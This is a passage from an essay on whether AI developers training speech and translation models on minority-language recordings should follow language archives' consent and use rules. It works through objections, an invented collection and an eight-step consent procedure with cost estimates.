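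Speakers could correct the researchers' translator without retraining it by supplying a list of preferred Nheengatu terms. The program inserts the relevant terms beside the Portuguese words before it translates. In tests on the constitution, this raised the share of listed terms that appeared in the translation from 48% to 57%. The researchers chose the current list themselves. The largest modern Nheengatu dictionary has a usable entry for only one of 54 legal terms that still cause problems, so speakers would first have to agree on the words.

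## Should developers be held to the rules of language archives?

IBM's researchers and their university partners stopped when the Guarani Mbya community asked them to, although no archive's rules required it. Many other developers build models from recordings of people they never meet, so nobody has a chance to ask them to stop. People who work on minority languages disagree about whether such developers should have to follow the rules that linguists and archives made for themselves.

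Those rules vary, but most of them deal with consent, limits on use and withdrawal after a complaint. A speech recogniser cannot have an archive's access levels, so the claim is only that developers should follow comparable rules. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The interests that archive rules protect are also at stake when a developer trains a model.
2. Training is a further use of a recording, and the speaker's earlier permission does not cover it.
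3. Developers can comply at a reasonable cost.
4. Whatever good compliance would prevent is not worth more than the interests it protects.

Premises 1 and 2 give speakers a claim on the developer, and premises 3 and 4 rule out the usual reasons for overriding it. All four may be true of one collection but not of another, so some of the disagreement comes from people having different collections in mind.

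### A model does not play the recording

People often restrict a recording to keep the wrong people from hearing it. Using the story about the stolen garden to train a speech recogniser can do little harm, because the neighbour's children cannot hear the story from the recogniser. If archive rules are only about who may listen, premise 1 is false for most recognisers.

But archives do more than keep material secret. PARADISEC, for example, bans commercial use even of recordings that anyone may hear. Steven Bird, who works on language technology at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia, warned in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020) that treating Indigenous knowledge as a commodity risks taking authority away from the local people who look after it, and so repeating the causes of language loss. If teenagers can get a clan's stories from a phone, they have less reason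 to visit the person entitled to tell them.

Pine and the First Peoples' Cultural Council point out that a voice clone harms a speaker even if nobody ever plays the original recording. Surveillance is another risk. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, warns in the AI Now Institute's *Linguistic Diversity* (2026) that language data can help states and companies understand what people are saying to each other.

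These replies are convincing for a voice synthesiser, and nearly as convincing for a language model trained on a clan's stories. They are much weaker for a speech recogniser trained on thousands of hours of public radio in a language like Hausa. The language's speakers may still fear surveillance, but leaving out one person's interview would not make them any safer.

### Listening and training

Someone who agreed to let researchers listen to a recording did not agree to let anyone publish a model made from it. One objection is that training is only a faster kind of listening. A linguist who learns Nafsan from PARADISEC's tapes needs no further permission to speak it, so by this argument a program trained on them should not need permission either.

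The comparison with a human learner is reasonable, but it does not justify every use of what was heard. A linguist who later publishes a dictionary or sells lessons can face new demands, as happened with the Hopi and Lakota materials. A linguist also cannot copy their knowledge of Nafsan onto a million phones, the way a developer could copy a model.

Another objection is that a language is shared, so any Luganda speaker can read sentences for Common Voice without asking the others, and a model would learn much the same sounds and grammar from any of them. This is a good argument against requiring a community body to approve every volunteer. It does not justify training on old tapes whose speakers never agreed to it. If a model would learn much the same from willing speakers, the developer can use them instead.

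The objection also does not settle what volunteers can agree to on behalf of others. According to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Melissa Omino, one of the legal scholars behind the NOODL licence, distinguishes language communities, which preserve a language, from data communities, which create datasets. Under this distinction, volunteers could license their own recordings without claiming to speak for everyone who uses the language.

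Chair has seen families disagree about recording. Younger people may want to record their language because it connects them to relatives, while older relatives say "absolutely not". Chair has no general answer and says that people in the field often ask themselves "who gives us permission". Premise 2 requires the agreement of the people recorded, but it does not settle whether anyone else must agree. Requiring that would take a further reason, such as a clan's right to a song.

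### Thousands of languages to ask

Following archive rules need not be expensive for new recordings. WAXAL's partners got consent from thousands of speakers, and the Hula translation platform cost very little to build. Large companies can also ask for consent. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Kevin Chan of Meta described a partnership in which language organisations give the company ten hours of transcribed speech or a few hundred written sentences (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age*, 2025). Chan said that Meta could do this only with the partners' agreement. Meta had earlier taken an average of four times as much speech per language from Bible readings.

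Consulting every community is difficult because there are so many languages. Africa alone has more than 2,000, and many languages have no council or tribal government that a developer could approach. Meta could not find speakers for most of the languages in its Bible project. If one team spent a month consulting each community, covering the project's 1,107 languages would take 92 years.

However, twenty teams could finish in under five years, and Meta could afford that many. A month per language may be optimistic, since Meta and Nunavut Tunngavik, an Inuit organisation in Arctic Canada, took about five years to translate parts of Facebook into Inuktitut. Even so, the scale objection is mostly a reason to expect careful developers to cover languages more slowly, and perhaps fewer of them, rather than a reason they couldn't start.

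Most current research is also on languages that have somebody to ask for consent. Liu and colleagues found 163 languages that abstracts of computational linguistics papers described as low-resource or something similar. Of these, 99 were widely spoken and well supported, like Bengali or Danish, and only 25 had few speakers and little support. The projects that have trouble finding somebody to ask are those that try to cover a thousand languages at once.

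Archives already have rules for people who cannot be found. At AILLA, for example, the manager decides if nobody replies. Comparable rules would therefore require a developer to search seriously and keep a record of the search, but not to get a reply. Because a developer benefits from treating silence as consent, someone else should decide whether it counts. Chair wants state-recognised language councils involved, along with the chief or village head who approves work locally. Governments sometimes favour one group of speakers over another, as the Mapuche leaders found, so a council's approval should not be the only evidence of consent.

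Following the rules can also mean losing most of a project's data. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) describes how a team led by Pine recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language. Community members told the team that it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died. Excluding those recordings left one speaker and 3.46 hours, about a seventh of the original. The team agreed and still built a speech synthesiser. A similar request might have ended the Nguna project, which had only one hour of transcribed speech.

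### Speakers left without services

The most serious objection to premise 4 is that strict rules could deny people services that speakers of larger languages take for granted. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies for Low Resource* (2019), which focuses on India, argued that leaving languages out of new technology further marginalizes vulnerable groups. The gap is still large. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that AI developers use widely, are in an African language. According to Marivate, 150 or more of the 2,144 African languages have some speech recognition.

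At the 2025 forum, Lars Ailo Bongo, who heads the Sámi AI Lab at the Sámi University College, said that few doctors and teachers know Indigenous languages and cultures, and that few psychological tests are suitable for people who speak these languages. He said AI could help these patients and pupils where no help exists now, but that the gap between them and the majority will widen if AI works only for the majority.

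Bongo also gave an example of legal protection making development harder. Lessons that adapt to each pupil depend partly on cognitive tests, so developers would need test results, including IQ scores, from Indigenous children. European law makes data about ethnicity especially hard to collect. Bongo, who is Indigenous, recalled that earlier researchers had tried to show that Indigenous people were less intelligent, but thinks researchers must now start collecting such data. Bongo suggests doing this in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special safeguards.

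So far, though, strict rules have not been the main reason for the gap. Common Crawl does not ask communities for permission and has still found very little text in African languages. Marivate uses the term "language data flaring", after the gas that oil companies burn off, for African material that sits unused in physical archives or unreadable formats. Sjur Moshagen, who has worked on Sámi language tools for 20 years, told the forum that the tools exist but companies often prevent people from installing them. For instance, Sámi spelling checkers cannot work as users expect in online office programs. As more money arrives, community rules might become the main obstacle.

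Bird doubts that the services are worth much to most speakers of small languages. Bird (2026) argues in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* that most people in the world are multilingual and already use one of a few dozen "contact languages" for information and work. Bird also argues that 90% of languages outside the most populous have no standard spelling, and that there will never be enough data for robust models of them. Bird proposed aiming speech recognition and translation at the contact languages, and working with the roughly 6,500 mainly spoken ones in other ways, in the 2024 paper *Must NLP be extractive?* (NLP is natural language processing, or computing with human language).

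This argument is persuasive for translating a weather forecast for someone who also speaks Spanish, but less so for an elderly patient who does not, or for people who want to use their own language for its own sake. Aili Keskitalo, a former president of the Sámi Parliament, told the forum that Sámi speakers should be able to use their language in emails, learning apps and voice assistants. The claim about data also looks too strong, because the Ikema recogniser already speeds up transcription even though it is far from robust.

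A better reply to the exclusion objection is that the people who would go without the service should decide whether it is worth the risk. Archive rules would let a community that needs a medical translator agree to one. This reply fails where leaders refuse but a patient would have agreed, or where nobody answers the request for consent. For a language with tens of millions of speakers, asking for the whole community's consent would achieve little, and premise 4 is probably false if compliance means asking for it.

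### Archives that break their own rules

Archives have not always been strict about consent, as the UCLA tapes and the light checks on depositors at the Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA) show. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* discusses today's scraping bots alongside older extractive models of language documentation. A developer may fairly ask why companies should meet a standard that universities failed to meet for decades.

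One argument for holding developers to the rules of language archives is that linguists adopted those rules after speakers complained about earlier failures, so developers can learn from the complaints without repeating the mistakes. Developers also have more reason to be careful, because they cannot recall published weights, whereas an archive that discovers a mistake can close access to the file.

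Still, the objection is partly fair, because an archive cannot reasonably demand proof that a speaker recorded in 1975 agreed to AI training if it has put the same tape on an open website without proof that she agreed to that. The archive should either require a login to access the tape or accept that it is also guessing about her consent.

### Who holds which view

The computational linguist Lane Schwartz would hold researchers to more than archive rules. In *Primum Non Nocere* (2022), Schwartz asks the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, to adopt an ethics policy for work with Indigenous languages. Of 9,602 abstracts from the association's main conferences and journals, more than 80% named no language, and only 11 mentioned an Indigenous language of North America. Schwartz thinks researchers should not simply add Indigenous languages to the ones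 they study as "very low resource" languages.

The policy would first require researchers to learn about colonisation and their own field's part in it. They would then have to produce something the community had asked for, accept the authority of its governing bodies over its language and data, and report to those bodies much as they report to a funder. Above all, they would have to do no harm, since "it is better to not engage than to cause harm".

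The policy goes well beyond the rules of an archive, which does not normally require a depositor to deliver what a community has asked for. It also leaves little room for the weighing in premise 4, and its rule against all harm is hard to apply when withholding a tool may harm people too. Its reach would also be limited. Meta's paper on the Bible recordings appeared in a journal that the association does not run, and many companies publish nothing about their data.

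Bird supports Indigenous control over data but would probably not be satisfied if developers only followed archive rules. In the 2026 paper, Bird also blames large AI companies for energy use, addictive products and the exploitation of workers, and consent forms would not prevent these harms.

*Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026) reviews AI projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut. Data colonialism is the idea that companies take people's data much as colonial powers took land and resources. The review finds both good practices and ethical failures, and concludes that real community agency and strict respect for Indigenous data sovereignty are vital. But all four languages are official somewhere, so a developer can usually find an institution to ask. The review therefore gives little help with languages that have no such institution.

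*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), led by Google researchers, agrees that data collection in these languages must not be extractive or repeat past exploitation. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) is more sceptical of such companies. It argues that the slogan "no language left behind", which Meta used for its 200-language translator, can support an extractive model of data labour.

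Meta's answer, as Chan presented it, is that open models give communities more control. Anyone can take a free model, train it further and add features, "and then you own what it is afterwards". This argument has some merit, because a community with an open model does not depend on a company's permission, unlike the Sámi developers whose spelling checkers do not work properly in other companies' programs.

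But *WaxalNet* had to keep the ban on commercial use from Meta's MMS, so "own" is too strong. Strangers can also still use and adapt the original model after a community improves its own copy. Most importantly, Chan's argument is about what people can do with a model after its release, and it does not justify training that model on data from people who never agreed. Meta could publish open models trained only on material that its partners had offered.

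People who favour open data in African language work mostly object to restrictions on data after it is collected, not to asking speakers for consent. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of datasets covering 111 languages, found that most of the datasets were openly licensed. It concluded that community engagement and open licensing can help produce large datasets without loss of quality. *Swivuriso* (2025), which describes a South African speech collection, notes that restricted datasets are hard for researchers in poorer countries to obtain. A rule that protects speakers in Limpopo from a foreign company could also exclude a student in Lusaka. The Swivuriso collection has an open licence, with guidance on responsible use.

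There is no single African position on openness, and others in the same field think it mainly helps the rich. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) raises the same concern as NOODL's drafters about better-funded foreign competitors, but also criticises closed datasets, whose paywalls can keep Africans out. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) reports concerns that the organisation's own licences, especially CC BY and CC0, sometimes unintentionally enable extraction. It adds that requiring data to be shared under a particular licence may conflict with the decision whether to share them at all. Carnegie Endowment (2024) studied three African language projects, including Masakhane, and described communities whose interests often conflict.

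### Positions in between

One compromise is for developers to announce which recordings they plan to use and leave out anything speakers object to. This would solve much of the scale problem. Many archives treat old recordings similarly, opening them by default and withdrawing them after a complaint.

An opt-out scheme suits a radio station with a lawyer much better than a storyteller's family with no internet connection. Notice would have to reach people in their own language, perhaps by radio, several months before training began, because an objection is far less effective afterwards. According to Chair, a community's refusal must be clear and on record. The scheme would also need a shared register of refusals, or every new developer would ask the same elders the same question.

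Another compromise is to keep strict rules only for vulnerable communities or sensitive material. Liu and colleagues' imaginary communities show why this is attractive, since a large language community with government support can protect itself better than a tiny one. Someone still has to decide who counts as vulnerable, however. Guaraní, for example, has millions of speakers, but its Indigenous speakers may not feel that the state protects them well.

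Sorting recordings by genre is no easier. A developer could agree to leave out ritual songs and use word lists freely, but the Mvskoke texts carried no warnings, and only people who knew the tradition recognised the dangerous ones. Valts Ernstreits, an activist for Livonian, a language of Latvia with fewer than 20 speakers, told the forum that in small communities all data is "hypersensitive". Even an ordinary recording identifies the person who made it. A sensible version of this compromise would therefore treat almost everything in a very small language as sensitive, but only particular genres in a large one.

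A third option allows research without further permission but requires it before release. Several African projects do something similar, but they distinguish research from commercial use. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* describes Lanafrica, which gives researchers free access and makes agreements with commercial users that send support back to language communities. CIPIT reports that Chris Emezue of Naija Voices suggests communities should co-own datasets and license them for non-commercial use by default.

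The rule should probably apply when a model is released rather than when it is sold, because a university that publishes a model for free can do as much harm with a cloned voice as a company that sells one. Linguists could then test whether a speech recogniser is possible before asking a community about it, and could demonstrate a working model instead of just describing one. Ernstreits would also let communities hold back a tool that does not meet their quality standards.

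The disadvantage is that researchers would ask permission only after doing the work, when they badly want the answer to be yes. Journals and funders often expect them to publish their models, so a doctoral student could lose a paper if the community refuses. A community would find it easier to refuse if it had already agreed with the researchers on what they could publish without the weights. The rule also would not suit every model. A team that wants to imitate an elder's voice should ask before it starts, because the family may object to anyone hearing the imitation, even in a laboratory.

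## One collection under three sets of rules

The disagreements over archive rules are easier to judge by looking at a single collection. The collection described here is invented, as are its language and its people.

An archive holds 40 hours of recordings in a language with 5,000 speakers. Of these, 25 hours are everyday stories that a linguist recorded within the past few years. The storytellers agreed to archiving, research and teaching, but nobody mentioned AI. Another 10 hours contain a ceremony that belongs to two families, and only their members may hear it. A researcher who has since died recorded the last 5 hours in the 1970s and left no record of what the speakers agreed to. The speakers have a language committee that most of them accept. A company wants to train a speech recogniser on all 40 hours and plans to publish the weights for anyone to download.

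### What each set of rules would do

Under archive terms, the company's request goes to the linguist, the collection's steward. The company would get nothing under AILLA's *Conditions of Use* or, on a strict reading, under PARADISEC's *Access Conditions*. ELAR's *How to use the archive* allows exceptions by written agreement, so the company could obtain the 25 hours of stories there, possibly before the storytellers had heard about the request.

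AILLA restricts a file for lack of informed consent only if the depositor asks. If nobody asked for the old tapes to be restricted, any registered user can open them, and a university team with no commercial purpose might train a model on them along with the stories. AILLA does ask users to get permission before making any derivative work, including a transcription.

The community licence in this example borrows from existing ones. Like kiyânaw's terms, it requires consent from the community and from every contributor. Like the Esethu licence, it charges companies a fee that pays for new recordings. The company must also delete its copies if a speaker withdraws, a duty that the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma imposes on users who break its agreement. If all the storytellers agree and the committee finds relatives who can speak for two of the five hours of old tape, the company could use 27 hours.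 If the committee refuses, the company can't use any of the collection.

AI developers usually gather data by scraping the web or by paying people for new recordings. A scraper could take the 30 hours that are not ceremonial if the archive had left them open. It could take the recording of the ceremony only if somebody had posted a copy elsewhere.

The paid route would leave the collection alone. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages from some 4,700 people. Contributors had to consent before using the recording app, and earned 2,000 shillings (about US$16) for each hour that passed a quality check. At their average output, 40 hours would take about 62 people, or one in 80 speakers of the invented language, and cost $640 in payments to speakers.

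| | Archive terms | Community licence | Web scraping | New paid recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the company asks | The linguist, as steward | The committee, each storyteller and relatives of people on the tapes | Nobody | Each new speaker, through an app |
| What it may do | Nothing commercial without a special agreement | Train a recogniser on agreed terms, and publish the weights only if the committee consents | Whatever the law allows where it makes the copies | Anything, if it gives credit |
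| Whom it pays | The archive, if it charges for supplying files | The storytellers, and a fund for new recordings | Nobody | Speakers and transcribers |
| What happens if a speaker withdraws | The archive closes the file, and the trained model stays as it is | The company deletes its copies and leaves the recording out of the next model | Probably nothing, because the company does not know who is speaking | The publisher can drop the recording from its next release, but other people keep their copies |
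| Hours used in training | 0, or 25 if the steward agrees | 0, or 27 if the committee agrees | Up to 30 | None of the 40, but as many new ones as it pays for |

For everyday speech, new paid recordings look like the best choice for the company, since they are cheap and every speaker knows what they are for. But they have two weaknesses. First, phone apps attract young people, while the most fluent speakers of a small language are often much older than 40. Among the Kenyan contributors whose age the project recorded, fewer than one in ten was over 40. Second, the community may have no say over the licence. The Kenyan project released its recordings under CC BY, with a request form to track users and a ban on surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. Its local mobilisers, often community leaders, recruited speakers but did not decide on the licence. That matters less for Kikuyu, with some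 eight million speakers, than for a language where 62 people could supply enough recordings for a recogniser that works on everyone.

The hours in the table also overstate how much speech a model would learn from. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) reports that cutting long silences and inaudible speech left about 70% of the original duration. At that rate, 27 hours would shrink to about 19. The validated share can be much smaller. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes volunteers in Peru who recorded 35.3 hours of spontaneous speech, of which 5.18 hours had been through validation by release.

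### A procedure in eight steps

None of the four columns would satisfy everyone. The archive may let a steward decide for the storytellers, the community licence can only leave out the ceremony, scraping is done without asking anyone, and paid recording bypasses the community as a group. Combining the best parts of each gives a procedure the company and the committee could follow together.

1. Trace the sources. For each recording, somebody finds out who is speaking, who made it, who holds the copyright and what the speaker agreed to. Archives already ask depositors for much of this. For the 1970s tapes, it means playing them to older people and asking whose voices they hear. The main cost is staff time, and the backlogs at Australia's Indigenous studies institute suggest that it can be considerable.

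2. State the use. The company writes down, in the speakers' language, what it will build, whether other people will be able to download it, and whether anyone could turn it into a synthetic voice. Wanzare and colleagues briefed contributors on their project and took questions before anyone recorded. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) goes further and would have communities write the consent templates themselves. Translation is cheap. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a Nigerian project on speech translation, paid translators $0.50 a sentence, so a statement of 40 sentences would cost $20.

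3. Find the deciding body. The invented collection has several. The committee can speak for the everyday stories as a set, the two families for their ceremony, and relatives for the people on the tapes. Rashid's team in Bangladesh held meetings, but only to inform and consult. The Miami Tribe asks anyone who contributes to its archive on behalf of a government for written proof of authority, and the company could ask the committee for the same. At the Kenyan project's rates for a venue, refreshments and an organiser's expenses, a one-day meeting for 50 people would cost about $170 before transport.

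4. Sort the material by sensitivity. Depositors already do this when they choose an access level. Here, committee members would have to hear all 30 hours outside the ceremony, because a story that the linguist thought harmless may not be. At the $27 an hour that Wanzare and colleagues paid people to review transcripts, that would cost at least $810. Suppose the listeners remove one hour about a family feud. The two families keep the ceremony out, and the company never needs to hear it. A recogniser trained without it will probably also be bad at transcribing ceremonial speech. Some communities would want that, and *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* calls it "productive non-recognition".

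5. Agree terms. These cover payment, permitted uses, withdrawal and what happens if the company is sold. Te Hiku Media, the Miami Tribe and the African licences offer models to copy. Paying the storytellers the Kenyan rate for the remaining 26 hours would cost $416. The slow part is reaching agreement. The European linguists who asked for Algonquian data waited about three months for an answer, which was no, and the Brazilian writing project took 13 months to get from a local assembly's approval to a signed agreement.

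6. Limit access technically. The committee could keep the recordings on its own computer and let the company's engineers train there, so that the files never leave. Fine-tuning on a few hours of speech can take under an hour, which makes this practical. The nearest existing example holds family histories instead of recordings. Kukutai describes Āhau, a Māori company whose app encrypts genealogies on families' own devices or on a computer that the family group runs, so that the company has no database of them.

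7. Decide separately on releasing the weights. The committee might allow the recogniser to run on the company's server for a year and then decide about downloads, once people have tried it. IBM's team likewise kept its Guarani Mbya models private. *The Esethu Framework* shows what happens when the terms are silent. The licence text has no clause on weights, and the lab behind it published the isiXhosa recognisers that it had fine-tuned on the data. The lab was the steward and may have had every right to do so, but a community that copied the licence would need to add a clause.

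8. Renew and audit. AILLA already reviews some restrictions every five years, and the Language Data Commons of Australia requires a plan for continuing access, worked out with the data's steward, according to LDaCA's *Access Policy*. The company would report each year on who uses the recogniser and which version of the data it learned from. Neither archive puts a price on this.

The company ends up with 26 hours of recordings, or about 18 after cutting silences. The steps with a known price cost roughly $1,400 in total, including one meeting, and transcription would probably cost much more. The Bambara transcribers had a machine's draft to correct, which wouldn't exist for a language with no speech recogniser. Diarra and colleagues cite an earlier Bambara project that took about 60 hours to transcribe each hour, apparently by hand. At that speed, 18 hours of speech would take 1,080 hours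 to transcribe.

The bill depends on whether transcribers are paid by the hour of audio or the hour of work. Wanzare and colleagues paid $38 "per hour" without making clear which they meant. At that rate, transcribing the invented collection would cost $684 by the hour of audio, or about $41,000 by the hour of work if transcribers were as slow as the early Bambara team. Transcribers that slow would earn only 63 cents per hour of work if paid by the hour of audio, so the terms should set pay by the hour of work.

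Licence fees are unlikely to cover such costs for a small language. *The Esethu Framework* projects that reinvested fees could turn its 10 hours of isiXhosa into 893 within a year. It starts from a monthly income worth 1% of what the first recordings cost, growing by 20% a quarter. That income alone would pay for less than two extra hours, so the projection must also assume something else, such as many customers. IsiXhosa has 8 million native speakers and might attract them, but a language with 5,000 speakers probably would not, so the committee should ask for its money at the start.

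### The ten questions and the dialect guidelines

The First Peoples' Cultural Council's *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026) provides a way to check the procedure. It comes with ten questions for communities to ask technology companies. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media was one of the contributors.

The first questions cover what the company intends to build, how it obtains free, prior and informed consent, where its training data came from and whom it consults during development. The next cover whether its policies fit the OCAP, CARE and FAIR principles, and whether it forms lasting relationships or works only on short projects. Later questions are about how qualified speakers test a model before release, who helps weigh the risks, and how the company responds to objections. The last two are about how it shares the benefits and what it has done for Indigenous languages since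 2019.

The other document is by Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, and sets out 12 guidelines for people who use large language models to build dictionaries, collections of text and other resources for dialects. Its main worry is that a model will quietly replace dialect forms with those of the more prestigious variety, as when an assistant "corrects" Tunisian Arabic towards the standard language. Most of the guidelines are therefore about text:

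- Three protect real speech and writing. Data that people produced should remain the core of any collection, projects should label machine-made text and not feed it back into training untested, and drafts should draw on real examples of the dialect.
- Three protect the dialect's forms, by keeping the original spelling beside any standardised one, naming the dialect in every prompt and tracking whether its distinctive features survive from one release to the next.
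- Two are checks, namely a review by native speakers before release and regular audits for drift.
- Four are about governance. Communities should help to decide the scope and release of a resource, access should have levels where safety or culture requires it, the project should publish its methods, and someone should look after the result in the long term.

| Step | In the ten questions | In the dialect guidelines | Has anyone done it at scale? |
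|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the sources | Yes | Yes | Yes, in archives |
| State the use | Yes | In part | Yes, for individual speakers |
| Find the deciding body | Yes | Yes | No, beyond information meetings |
| Sort by sensitivity | No | Yes | Yes for listeners, no for training |
| Agree terms | Yes | Yes | No, only for single collections and tools |
| Limit access technically | No | Yes | Yes for archive files, no for training on a community's own computers |
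| Decide separately on weights | In part | In part | No |
| Renew and audit | Yes | Yes | No, for trained models |

Both documents call for competent speakers to test the result before release, but the eight steps did not require this. The test belongs with the decision on the weights, because a committee cannot sensibly approve a recogniser that nobody has tried. The questions also require the company to show how it knows that the speakers it works with have authority to share what belongs to the community. The company in the example would have to do this for each family, and the committee's assurance might not be enough.

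The questions also don't require a company to treat a ceremony differently from a story about fishing, or to say where it will keep the files. The accompanying advice from Pine and the Council covers access, and its rule that the community should own all data and models is stricter than the procedure. Under that rule, the company could build the recogniser for the committee but could not own it. This would suit a charity or a contractor better than a company that wants a product, and many companies would decline. The committee may still prefer the rule, because it could switch off a recogniser it owned.

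Zaghouani's guidelines need more adjustment because, as Zaghouani notes, they do not fully address the problems speech raises, including how to track the origin of each piece of audio. Nobody has yet studied whether the people who build such resources find the guidelines usable. The spelling rule still applies directly to the invented collection. If the transcribers standardise what the storytellers said, the recogniser will learn the standard forms and may write them even when a speaker uses a village form. Keeping a second, literal transcript would prevent that but add to the 1,080 hours.

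Each of the untried steps needs people in every community who have time to do it. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, suggests three ways to share some of that burden, all as directions for future research. Data trusts could manage consent for several communities at once, developers could test models inside systems that communities control, and royalties could pay for the contributors' work. A trust that served fifty small languages could afford a lawyer and an engineer, which the committee in the example cannot. But it would be one more body deciding for speakers, and the two families might not trust it with a decision about their ceremony.
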